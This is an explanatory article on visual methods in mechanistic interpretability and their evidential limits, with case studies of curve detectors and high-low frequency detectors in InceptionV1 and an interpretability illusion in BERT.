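# Visual inspection as a route to mechanistic discoveries in neural networks

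## What can be drawn from inside a neural network, and what a drawing can prove

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate steps of the computation represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying what the parts of a trained network compute. Researchers can measure every number inside the network, but it is hard to know what those numbers represent.

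Much of the research on how neural networks work starts when a researcher turns some of a network's numbers into an image, a grid or a scatter plot and notices a pattern. Several of the best-known findings in the field began this way. These patterns can also mislead, partly because any picture leaves out most of the network and partly because people find patterns in almost anything. To judge what a picture can establish, a reader needs to know roughly how networks compute and how the picture was made.

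### How the two kinds of network compute

A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in a small patch of its input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron takes a greyscale patch of three by three pixels as input, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, and its bias is −0.5. If the left column of the patch holds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 and the right column 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 and the activation is 1.7. An all-white patch gives a weighted sum of 0, and adding the bias makes the total negative, so the activation is 0. A patch with the bright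 side on the left also gives 0. The neuron responds to a vertical edge with dark on the left and light on the right, and a reader can see this from its nine weights.

The network applies the same neuron at every position of the image, which produces a map of activations. Many networks then shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are the maps from the layer below. Its weights connect it to other neurons instead of pixels, so a reader cannot interpret them without knowing what those neurons do. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has around 10,000 neurons, according to the online journal Distill.

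Transformers, the design behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, in vision transformers, patches of an image). Each position in the sequence has a long vector of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Some layers consist of neurons that work on one position at a time, and the rest consist of attention heads, which move information between positions.

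For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It then scores that position and every earlier one by multiplying the matching entries of the current position's query and the other position's key, and adding up the products. The current position's query is also compared with its own key in this way. Suppose the third token of a sentence gets scores of 0, 2 and 1 for tokens one, two and three. The softmax function raises the number e to each score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by the total to get weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If their first entries are 1, 5 and 2, the first entry of the sum is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 5 + 0.24 × 2, or about 3.9. The head multiplies the resulting vector by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the third position.

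In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in one neuron or in a combination of neurons (a "direction" in the space of a layer's activations). A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation.

### Six ways to draw a network

To make a feature visualization, a researcher starts from an image of random noise, works out how each pixel would have to change to raise a chosen neuron's activation, nudges all the pixels that way, and repeats the step many times. The procedure searches for

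x̂ = the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation, usually added up over all positions, and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. Without the penalty the search tends to end in fine speckle that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain. The person making the picture therefore has to choose a restraint. One can punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or confine the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, is able to produce. Stronger restraints give more lifelike pictures, and with them more doubt about whether a given detail came from the neuron or from the restraint.

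A single optimum is also a single image, and a neuron may respond to several different-looking things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert get around this by optimizing a batch of images together and rewarding them for being unlike one another. For each image they compute a table

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p)

in which fᵢ(p) is the activation of neuron i at position p. The table records which neurons in a layer are active together, and so captures something like the image's texture. The diversity term is

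C = − Σ cos(G(a), G(b)), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two tables written out as vectors. The search then maximizes activation and C jointly. The term has a cost: the pressure to differ can bring in irrelevant details, stray eyes for example.

Even a varied batch of visualizations shows only the top of a neuron's range. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule for predicting a neuron's activations from its visualizations can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between its maximum and minimum. This is because for any network there is another with the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs but very different activations elsewhere. That is a worst-case result, and typical neurons may be more predictable. The paper's measurements on an ordinary network, InceptionV1,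 are more troubling. Geirhos and colleagues fed visualizations of the network's output classes back into it. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a class's visualization and photographs of that class produced activations about as dissimilar as those from photographs of unrelated classes. They also built a version of the network in which every output neuron displayed some other neuron's visualization, while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They advise using the method for exploration and never for confirmation.

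Dataset examples are real inputs rather than artificial images. The researcher runs a large collection of them through the network, sorts them by how strongly one neuron responded, and displays some, usually the top nine or ten. These examples don't show why the neuron responded. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk, Olah shows a neuron whose top images are all dogs' heads and asks how one would know that it isn't detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization helped there, because the optimized image had a snout, eyes and fur in their proper arrangement. The choice of collection and the decision to show only the top of the ranking matter as much as the choice of neuron.

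Weights can be drawn too. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights, five by five for instance, connects two neurons in neighbouring layers, with one weight for each relative position. If positive and negative weights are coloured differently, the grid shows where the earlier neuron excites the later one and where it inhibits it. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) place a feature visualization beside each neuron as a sort of automatic variable name, so anyone who misreads that image will also misread the weights. A neuron may have hundreds of inputs, so somebody has to choose which grids to draw. People usually choose those with the largest weights, but Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the long tail of small weights matters.

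Researchers also often multiply weights through several layers to show indirect connections. This ignores the step that turns negative sums into zeros, and it can hide a strong connection. For example, one neuron responds to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A neuron two layers back excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the drawing shows hardly any connection between the neurons, although the connection is strong.

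Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, also make drawn weights hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. They suspect that networks fit more features into a layer than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which they call superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from 2026, still treats superposition as the main obstacle to reading weights directly. Researchers have tried two ways around it. One is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set, in the hope that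 each direction has one meaning. The other, used by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is to train the language model itself with most of its weights held at zero. They find small, readable circuits for simple tasks, but this method produces a more readable network and doesn't directly explain the ones people use.

Drawing an attention pattern requires no optimization. The pattern is a grid with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from, shaded darker for larger weights. The third row in the example above would show 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The grid does not show the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of weight matrices determines where a head reads and a separate set determines what it moves, so if a token's value vector is tiny, the head moves almost nothing from it even where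 the square is dark. Every row must also sum to one, so dark squares appear even in a sentence where the head has no role. The person drawing the pattern chooses the head, the text and whether to average over heads. Averaging can hide a head that behaves differently from the rest.

Activation heatmaps lay one neuron's activations over the image as colour. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that did this live for every layer on webcam input, and reported that watching the values change as they moved things around gave them useful intuitions. A heatmap shows where a neuron responds but not why. In late layers even the location is imprecise, because each neuron there draws on a region much larger than the coloured cell. The person making the map chooses which neuron to show, or how to summarise many neurons, and also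 chooses the colour scale, which can make a small difference look large.

The last kind of picture represents a layer's activations for each input as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, then projects many such points onto the page. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the points spread out most and discards the others. UMAP, a more flexible method, is designed to keep neighbouring points close together, but it distorts long distances to do so. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used UMAP to plot the last-layer activations of Google's language model BERT for 624,712 sentences from four text collections, and saw a separate cluster for each collection. Because the projection itself can create clusters, they also trained a simple classifier on the full 768-dimensional vectors, and it easily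 distinguished most of the collections. A small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations is called a probe.

### Five grades of evidence

Each of these pictures suggests a description of what part of the network does, such as that a neuron detects edges or that an attention head reads from the previous word. How much to believe the description depends on whether and how the researcher then tests it. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for their reading of one family of neurons and recommend them as a general toolkit. These arguments, together with methods that came into use for language models, fall into five grades of evidence.

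1. The picture fits a description. Someone looks at the images or the plot and can put into words what the pattern is.
2. The description holds on new or constructed inputs. The researcher tries a different dataset, or makes stimuli in which one property varies, such as the angle of a line, and plots the response against it. That plot is a tuning curve.
3. The weights show how the response arises. Starting from what the earlier neurons do, one can follow the arithmetic to the behaviour of the later one.
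4. An intervention changes behaviour as predicted. In an ablation the researcher removes or neutralizes a component. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. When Olah's team removed a detector of right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right.
5. The finding predicts something nobody had looked for. Olah and colleagues suggest an example: a feature that turns up first in an artificial network and only afterwards in a brain.

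A finding need not reach these grades in order. It can reach the fourth without the third, as when an ablation works exactly as expected but the weights remain unexplained. It can also score high on the second without reaching the fourth, since a probe may recover a property very accurately from activations that the rest of the network never uses.

People most often go wrong by overlooking the gap between the first two grades. Suppose a network trained on photographs of food has a neuron whose nine strongest images are all strawberries, and its feature visualization is a red surface with pale flecks. "Strawberry detector" fits both pictures. The activation is around 9 for the top images, but only 0.4 for a photograph of unripe strawberries, which are green but have the same shape. A red tablecloth with white dots gets 8. The neuron responds to pale dots on red, and hardly anything in the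 food photographs has those except strawberries. Both pictures were accurate, but the description claimed more than they showed, and the dataset contained no images that could have revealed the error.

*Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, contains a real example close to this. A simple visualization of one neuron suggests that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. With a diversity term added, some of the images have no eyes, and fur texture becomes a better description. One of the neuron's dataset examples is a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of fur.

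Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more awkward case. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages the top sentences opened with dates, and on sentences from novels they had people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Each set was coherent and each supported a different description. The team then had two annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of neurons. They also found one for 82 percent of randomly chosen directions, and for 14 percent of sets drawn at random. Finding a pattern in the top examples, then, does little to show that a neuron is a special unit of meaning, at least in this layer of this model. (Experiments on image networks have since measured how accurately people read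 such pictures.)

### From preferred stimuli to the microscope

Feature visualization comes from neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) connects it to the search for the "preferred stimuli" of single brain cells. Erhan and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks in 2009.

Four years later, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) made looking inside image networks seem practically useful. Its method takes a single activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels, using a record of where each pooling maximum was. The result is an image that keeps the parts of the input responsible for the activation. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the nine photographs that activated it most strongly seemed to have nothing in common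 until the backward projections highlighted the grass behind the subjects.

They checked the method by sliding a grey square over an image. When the square covered the region that the projection had highlighted, the activation dropped sharply, which is evidence of the second grade. They also used the pictures to redesign the then-leading network. Its first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and its second layer showed artifacts that they blamed on the filters moving four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and halved the step, and the error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. This result supports the use of visual inspection, but they made both changes together, and a finer first layer might have helped regardless of what the pictures showed.

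In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg and colleagues (2014) found that the backward projection gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) makes the broader complaint that interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

The 2017 Distill article had made feature visualization close to a standard tool, and in March 2020 *Zoom In* argued for building a science on it. Olah and colleagues compare the moment to the arrival of the microscope. They say microscopes languished for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They argue that the discovery of cells, though qualitative, changed biology by giving biologists new objects to study. In 1839 Theodor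 Schwann made three claims about cells, two of which lasted and one of which was badly wrong. In the same spirit, Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks: features are the basic units of networks and people can understand them, weights connect features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call their evidence for the third claim anecdotal.

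The comparison with Hooke's drawing of cork is a fair defence of publishing drawings but a weaker reason to believe them. The cork existed before Hooke looked at it, whereas an optimizer creates a feature visualization under constraints that a person chose. *Zoom In* does not use the analogy as proof. It requires claims about circuits to be falsifiable, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

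### Whether neurons track anything describable

When the essay appeared, researchers disagreed about whether there was anything of this sort to find. Textbook accounts of deep learning described edges building into parts and parts into objects, and several papers reported neurons for sentiment, faces or cars. But another paper found that networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rely on texture more than shape. A different one traced much of their accuracy to patterns too faint for people to see, and some argued that researchers had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. Olah thought the debate had stalled because machine learning "doesn't have a tradition of evaluating these kinds of claims."

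Some of the disagreement was about words. Olah and colleagues note that people had no settled way to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. They define a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person can articulate, even if the response is noisy. The invented strawberry neuron is meaningful on that definition, even though the property it responds to isn't the presence of strawberries. The sceptic has to argue that for most neurons, no short description would hold up on new inputs, however patiently one revised it.

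In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose neurons that seem to respond to curved lines as their test case. Almost everyone accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubted that other neurons detect ears or cars. Curve detection falls in between. Curves are also easy to draw by computer in any size and orientation, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so someone can trace every connection back to the image.

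## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

According to the contributions list in the 2020 article on curve detectors, Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that some of InceptionV1's neurons formed a family, each responding to curves facing a different way. He wrote early versions of programs that plotted their responses, and he and Nick Cammarata then refined them together. Olah was most likely looking at feature visualizations when he noticed the family, although the entry doesn't identify the images. Each visualization contains much the same arc at a different angle, which makes the resemblance obvious.

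Figures in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper already hinted at neurons that respond to curves. A family of these neurons is easier to test than a single one, because if ten neurons are rotated copies of one detector, rotating an image should shift the response from one neuron to the next.

Cammarata and his co-authors write that they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. They expected the rest to take a week but spent months on it. Their first impression turned out to be largely right, which raises the question of what the extra months added.

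It is easy to show that an image contains a curve when one of these neurons responds strongly. The team mostly set out to defend four stronger claims, each of which could fail: the curve itself causes the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; the response persists when size, colour, brightness or texture changes; the neuron has no other function; and the ten neurons together cover every orientation. A glance at ten pictures can't establish any of these, and the claim about orientations turned out to be not quite true.

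### Curves or clocks

The ten neurons are in a layer called 3b. Most of the tests concern one of them, 3b:379, because some of the work required a lot of manual labour.

The team first tried to get feature visualization to produce something other than a curve by optimizing batches of images with the diversity term, but every image still contained a curve. This test would probably have revealed a neuron that responded about equally to curves and, say, dogs' ears. However, the team points out that feature visualization would miss a weak response to something quite different.

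To check the weaker responses, "Curve Detectors" examines the neuron's sum before negative values are set to zero. For 3b:379, this sum averages about −200 across ImageNet and is positive in 11 percent of cases. Among the positive cases, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises. The paper samples images at random from the whole range, instead of taking only the top nine, and orders them by activation. The highest activations come from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak positive ones come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Sums around zero come mostly from straight lines and images with no arc, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative sums come from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

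The negative end of the display is the most persuasive part. The images that excited the neuron least were also curves, but they faced the opposite way. We could not have predicted this from a description based only on the images that excited the neuron most.

Many of the top images were clocks, however, so perhaps 3b:379 was a clock detector. An activation is one number for a whole patch of an image, so it doesn't show which part of the patch mattered. Cammarata proposed to settle the question with attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. An earlier neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to 3b:379. Suppose three earlier neurons have activations of 4, 2 and 5, and weights of 3, −1 and 0.1. They contribute 12, −2 and 0.5, so the most active neuron contributes little.

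The team then ran feature visualization on all the contributions at once, ignoring their signs so that inhibition would show up as well as excitation. This gives a drawing of whatever in the photograph raised or lowered the neuron's activation. The drawings showed curves, as one would expect if clocks excite the neuron because they have round edges.

The division is slightly less exact than this suggests. Olah and colleagues mention that curve neurons receive their input through a small intermediate layer, and they multiply the weights through it, which is only an approximation. A bigger limitation is that the layer below, 3a, has its own curve neurons. A drawing assembled from their contributions will contain a curve wherever they respond, whether or not a curve is actually there.

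Olah proposed a cruder test, in which Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 responded to them. Equal numbers of images came from each 100-unit band of activation. A "curve" had roughly the same orientation as the one in the feature visualization and ran across most of the image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one serious defect, such as a corner interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" differed from the visualization's orientation by more than 45 degrees, and "unrelated" images had no curve. The groups separated cleanly when the team compared the labels with the activations.

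This is much better evidence than a description written while looking at the top images. The annotators who found patterns in random directions of BERT could propose any description that fitted. Cammarata had to apply one fixed description to images without knowing their activations, so his labels could easily have failed to match them. Still, he did all the labelling himself and already knew the neuron well.

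The neuron's responses also differed from the labels fairly often. Many images excited 3b:379 although Cammarata had put them in neither of the two curve groups. By then he had looked at hundreds of curves and was seeing afterimages, so he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The attribution drawings for many of the disputed images contained subtle curves, and the team suggests that in these cases the neuron is better than a person at finding them. That may be true, but the drawings would contain curves even if the neurons in 3a had responded by mistake, so they can't show whether the neuron was right. Having another person check the images would have been a better test.

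### Measuring a response that rarely happens

Sampling equally from every band of activations hides how rare strong activations are. When the team weighted the labelled images by how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations became too rare to see on the plot. Worse, most of the images labelled "curve" seemed to fall where the neuron responded weakly or not at all.

A low rate of labelling mistakes could by itself make the neuron seem to miss most curves. Suppose that out of a million patches, 1,000 excite the neuron strongly, and 900 of these are curves. Another 890,000 patches don't excite it at all. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1 percent of those, he adds 8,900 false misses, and the neuron will seem to have detected only one curve in eleven. For this reason the team didn't publish the usual plot of the share of curves the neuron detects against the share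 of its detections that are correct.

They used another measure, which they call contribution to expected value. For an activation x it is

x · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of that activation. Adding this up over all activations gives the neuron's average activation, so the measure divides the average between weak and strong responses. An activation of 10 that occurs in 1 percent of patches contributes 0.1. An activation of 500 that occurs in 0.02 percent of patches contributes 0.1 as well.

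The exponential fall-off gives an estimate of how much this matters. Let m be the average activation among the patches that excite the neuron. Patches with an activation above t make up e^(−t/m) of these patches and contribute (1 + t/m) · e^(−t/m) of the total activation. Those with more than three times the average activation therefore make up about 5 percent of the patches and contribute about 20 percent of the total.

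By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the output of 3b:379. This means that a little over half of the neuron's total output over a great many photographs would come from patches where Cammarata saw a curve facing roughly the right way. The figure does not measure the neuron's accuracy.

The team considers the 55 percent figure conservative because max pooling in later layers gives strong responses extra influence. They attribute the remaining 45 percent to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the neuron by accident. Both explanations are plausible, but the team doesn't say how much each accounts for, and part of the remainder could still reflect a modest second function. The figure is consistent with the neuron being a curve detector, but stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the team controlled the images.

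### Drawn curves and drawn angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and their angles and radii aren't labeled. The team first worked around this by rotating photographs that excited a curve neuron and recording how the whole family responded. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around one orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's began, as Olah's idea of a family predicts.

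The researchers then drew their own curves, as neuroscientists had done to study curve-sensitive cells in brains. Some of these drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Photographs seldom contain a clean arc with nothing around it, so these high activations partly reflect how unusual the drawings are. More importantly, the strongest responses came from drawings whose orientation and curvature resembled those in the feature visualization. The researchers also varied the colour, and whether the curve was a line or the edge of a filled shape, and confirmed that these changes make little difference.

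A heatmap of the responses, with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other, shows a triangle. The neuron responds to gentle curves only within a narrow range of orientations, and the range widens as the curves tighten. This is because a tighter arc covers more directions, and a full circle covers all of them.

The triangle has wisps in it, however, where a barely perceptible change in a drawing can shift the activation by several standard deviations. There was no sign of this in the feature visualizations or the photographs. The team describes curve detectors as fragile, and finds the same weakness in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They changed only two properties of a drawing, and they expect that someone free to alter every pixel could disrupt the detectors far more. The name "curve detector" therefore describes how the neuron usually behaves, and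 an adversary could probably find images for which the description fails.

The curve neurons respond a little to straight edges in the right orientation, so they might respond to any shape, curved or not, with a boundary running the right way. The team tested this by drawing angles, each made of two straight arms. On a heatmap, the responses form two thin lines, and along each line one arm of the angle runs in the direction of the curve's tangent. The response is strongest where the lines meet, at the angle that looks most like the curve. As the team rounded off the corner in steps, the peak response grew and the space between the two lines gradually filled in.

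Curve detectors respond partially to a corner, and their response grows as the corner is rounded into an arc. If the detectors responded equally to any boundary in the right direction, rounding the corner should have made little difference. The team admits that nobody can draw every possible shape, and angles are one kind among many. But corners are a good test because they are about as close to curves as a shape can get without being curved.

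### Reading the circuit and writing it again

A neuron could pass all these tests without anyone knowing how it works, so Olah and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights. Layer 3a contains line detectors and cruder curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these to each curve neuron in 3b. When an early and a later curve detector have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron thus adds up the evidence for short curves at each point along a longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

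This explains why the most negative sums the team had seen came from curves facing the wrong way. It would also explain why curve neurons in 3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the team calls an echo, while those in 3b have no such response. An early detector for the opposite orientation responds strongly to such a curve, and its negative weights would cancel the echo.

The circuit starts with simple edge filters in the first layer. These feed rough line detectors, which feed proper lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve neurons of 3b. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah says the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. That many parameters is manageable because the weights rotate along with the curve. Someone who has understood the grids for one curve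 neuron has nearly understood the other nine, and the same is true of the lines and edges below them. This symmetry cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Olah and colleagues say they don't know what the many small weights do, although they see no sign in them of a second cause of activation.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by rebuilding the circuit from scratch. Olah made the replica by starting with a network whose weights were all zero and writing a small Python program to fill them in. Olah's slides describe the program as setting weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata expanded the replica for the article.

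Olah set the weights without consulting the trained ones, and the team calls the result a clean-room reimplementation. In software, that phrase usually means the programmer has never seen the original, but Olah had. *Curve Circuits* credits him with many of the first weight diagrams and with the earliest understanding of how lines and edges make up a curve detector. The replica therefore can't show that someone new to the network would arrive at the same design, but it does show that Olah's explanation was complete enough to implement. That is a hard standard to meet, because a vague explanation doesn't specify the weights.

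The handwritten neurons respond to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the trained ones do. But the trained neurons also respond to curves in almost any colour or material, and the handwritten ones lack this robustness. Testing on drawn curves therefore favoured the handwritten neurons. It also left out much of what the trained circuit does, since Cammarata found that the network's shape neurons draw on increasingly sophisticated texture and colour neurons in higher layers. The explanation covers the geometry of curve detection well, but much less of what makes the detectors work in photographs.

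A further test is to splice the handwritten replica into the trained network in place of the original, which Olah told 80,000 Hours is possible. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes that the inserted curve neurons mostly recovered the original performance. This result is more impressive the more performance the network loses without any curve neurons.

Nanda's remark comes from *200 COP in MI*, a list of 200 "concrete open problems" in mechanistic interpretability, two of which concern this circuit. One is to add colour to the replica and see how much more performance it recovers. The other is to apply causal scrubbing, a method from the research organisation Redwood. The researcher specifies which parts of a computation matter according to a hypothesis, then replaces everything else with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.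 Nanda expects this to be difficult for images, because it is hard to make two photographs that differ in exactly one respect. The replica makes such a test more desirable because it proves that the algorithm the team describes can detect curves, but a trained network might also run other algorithms in the small weights that nobody has explained.

### Colours, combs and cups

In the original feature visualizations, the two sides of the curve have vivid, contrasting colours that are easy to see but hard to interpret. According to Olah in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the neuron responds more strongly when the colour changes across the curve, whatever the two colours are, and the optimizer pushes that difference to an extreme. Without this explanation, a viewer might conclude that the neuron responds to a certain pair of colours.

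In the visualizations, short lines stick out at right angles along the curve, like the teeth of a comb. These combs have no established explanation, but Cammarata and his colleagues list several theories. Wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, so real curves may often come with perpendicular lines. The neurons may help to detect fur. Perpendicular lines may also provide the greatest contrast with the curve. Or the combs may be a by-product of how the network builds line detectors. A line detector has to ignore repeating textures, so it needs some inhibition from lines parallel to the one it detects, and excitation from perpendicular lines may be a simple way to limit that inhibition.

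The team does not favour any of these theories. Two facts count against the ones about particular objects. Combs appear around almost every feature the network builds from lines, and they also appear in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of buildings and scenes. Neither fact is decisive, because buildings have many right angles. In a study of a macaque's visual cortex, the images that most excited one cell included something similar, a circular shape with lines sticking out of it, but the team calls this weak evidence.

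In the next layer up, 4a, it is less clear whether neurons that respond to curves should be called curve detectors. The tuning curve of neuron 4a:406 suggests that it detects upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The dataset examples, which show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, explain these extra responses, and the team concludes that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Here the photographs helped correct a misleading impression from the drawn stimuli, the reverse of what happened with the clocks. The team acknowledges that choosing between an abstract shape and an object in the world is a judgement call at this depth.

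Layer 3b may be unusually easy to understand by visual inspection. Cammarata and his colleagues believe researchers can usually understand a neuron family's main function at a glance. By Olah's count in 2020, the team understood about 80 percent of the neurons in the early layers, but only about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 in the whole network.

### The missing orientations

The most consequential flaw in the original account was visible in one of the team's own plots. Cammarata had devised the radial tuning curve, which shows each neuron's response as a bulge on a circle, at the angle of the curves that excite it. If the ten neurons cover every orientation, the bulges should go all the way round, but the plot for layer 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team noticed the gaps and partly explained them by pointing to the layer's "double curve" neurons, which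 respond to curves in two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

A neuron with two unrelated orientations is an obvious suspect for superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, investigated this with sparse autoencoders. If x is the vector of a layer's activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder learns to approximate it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

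where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in this particular input. A penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Gorton trained an autoencoder on the part of layer 3b that contains the curve neurons, with eight times as many directions as neurons, and then tested the directions on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's team had used. Some responded almost exactly as the known curve neurons do. Others responded to curves at angles where the ten neurons had left a gap.

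Nobody could have found these detectors by viewing neurons one at a time, because each detector is a combination of neurons, and a picture of any one neuron also shows whatever else that neuron responds to. The radial plot showed where to look because it displayed the whole family together, which made a gap visible. These detectors make the claim that curve detectors cover every orientation more plausible, provided that it refers to directions in the layer and not just to the ten neurons.

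The autoencoder split one of the double curve neurons into three main features. Two each responded to a single orientation, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature's strongest activation fell and those of the two single features grew. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that how cleanly the neuron splits depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

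Gorton took dataset examples from ten levels of activation, not only the top, to guard against the kind of illusion that Bolukbasi's team found in BERT. Gorton also discovered that a popular software copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalization step, which significantly changed the network's behaviour, and corrected it before making the pictures. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples without a systematic survey. The evidence for the new curve detectors consists of feature visualizations, photographs and drawn curves. The paper doesn't trace the weights that produce the detectors or test how the network behaves without them.

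## High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The researchers who found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in layer 3a of InceptionV1 had not anticipated such a feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that these neurons confused them at first. The neurons are therefore a better test than curve detectors of whether researchers who look at pictures of a network recognize only the features they already have in mind. Neuroscientists had already found brain cells that respond to curves, so many people would have guessed that an image network contains something similar.

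High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to a change in spatial frequency, which is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Fur and gravel contain a lot of high-frequency detail, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall contains very little. A detector responds when one side of its patch of the image has a fine pattern and the other side is smooth. The two sides can be equally bright, as with a grey jumper in front of an equally grey wall.

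Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, report that they came across the neurons during a systematic survey of the network's early layers. Olah was the first to identify them as worth studying. The survey mattered because it didn't start from a list of features to look for, and a list of familiar concepts would not have included this feature.

### Fine on one side, smooth on the other

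Each neuron's feature visualization shows a dense pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, with the dividing line at a different angle for each neuron. Schubert and colleagues argue that these images show what causes a neuron to respond, since every pixel that differs from the starting noise is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly. This is slightly overstated, because the penalty on unnatural images also affects the pixels.

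The penalty makes the smooth half of the picture especially hard to interpret. If a neuron responded to fine texture on the left and ignored the right, the penalty might smooth out the right side, and the result could look much like the visualization of a real high-low frequency detector. When the team added the diversity term for one of the neurons, 3a:136, every image in the batch kept the contrast between the two sides. This is good evidence against a second, unrelated trigger, but it doesn't show that the neuron's response depends on one side being smooth.

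The team then looked at the photographs that activated 3a:136 most. Many showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. Because a watermark has no object boundary in the usual sense, the team concluded that the neurons detect the change in frequency itself rather than the edges of objects. This check is narrower than the one for curves, which covered the neuron's whole range of activation.

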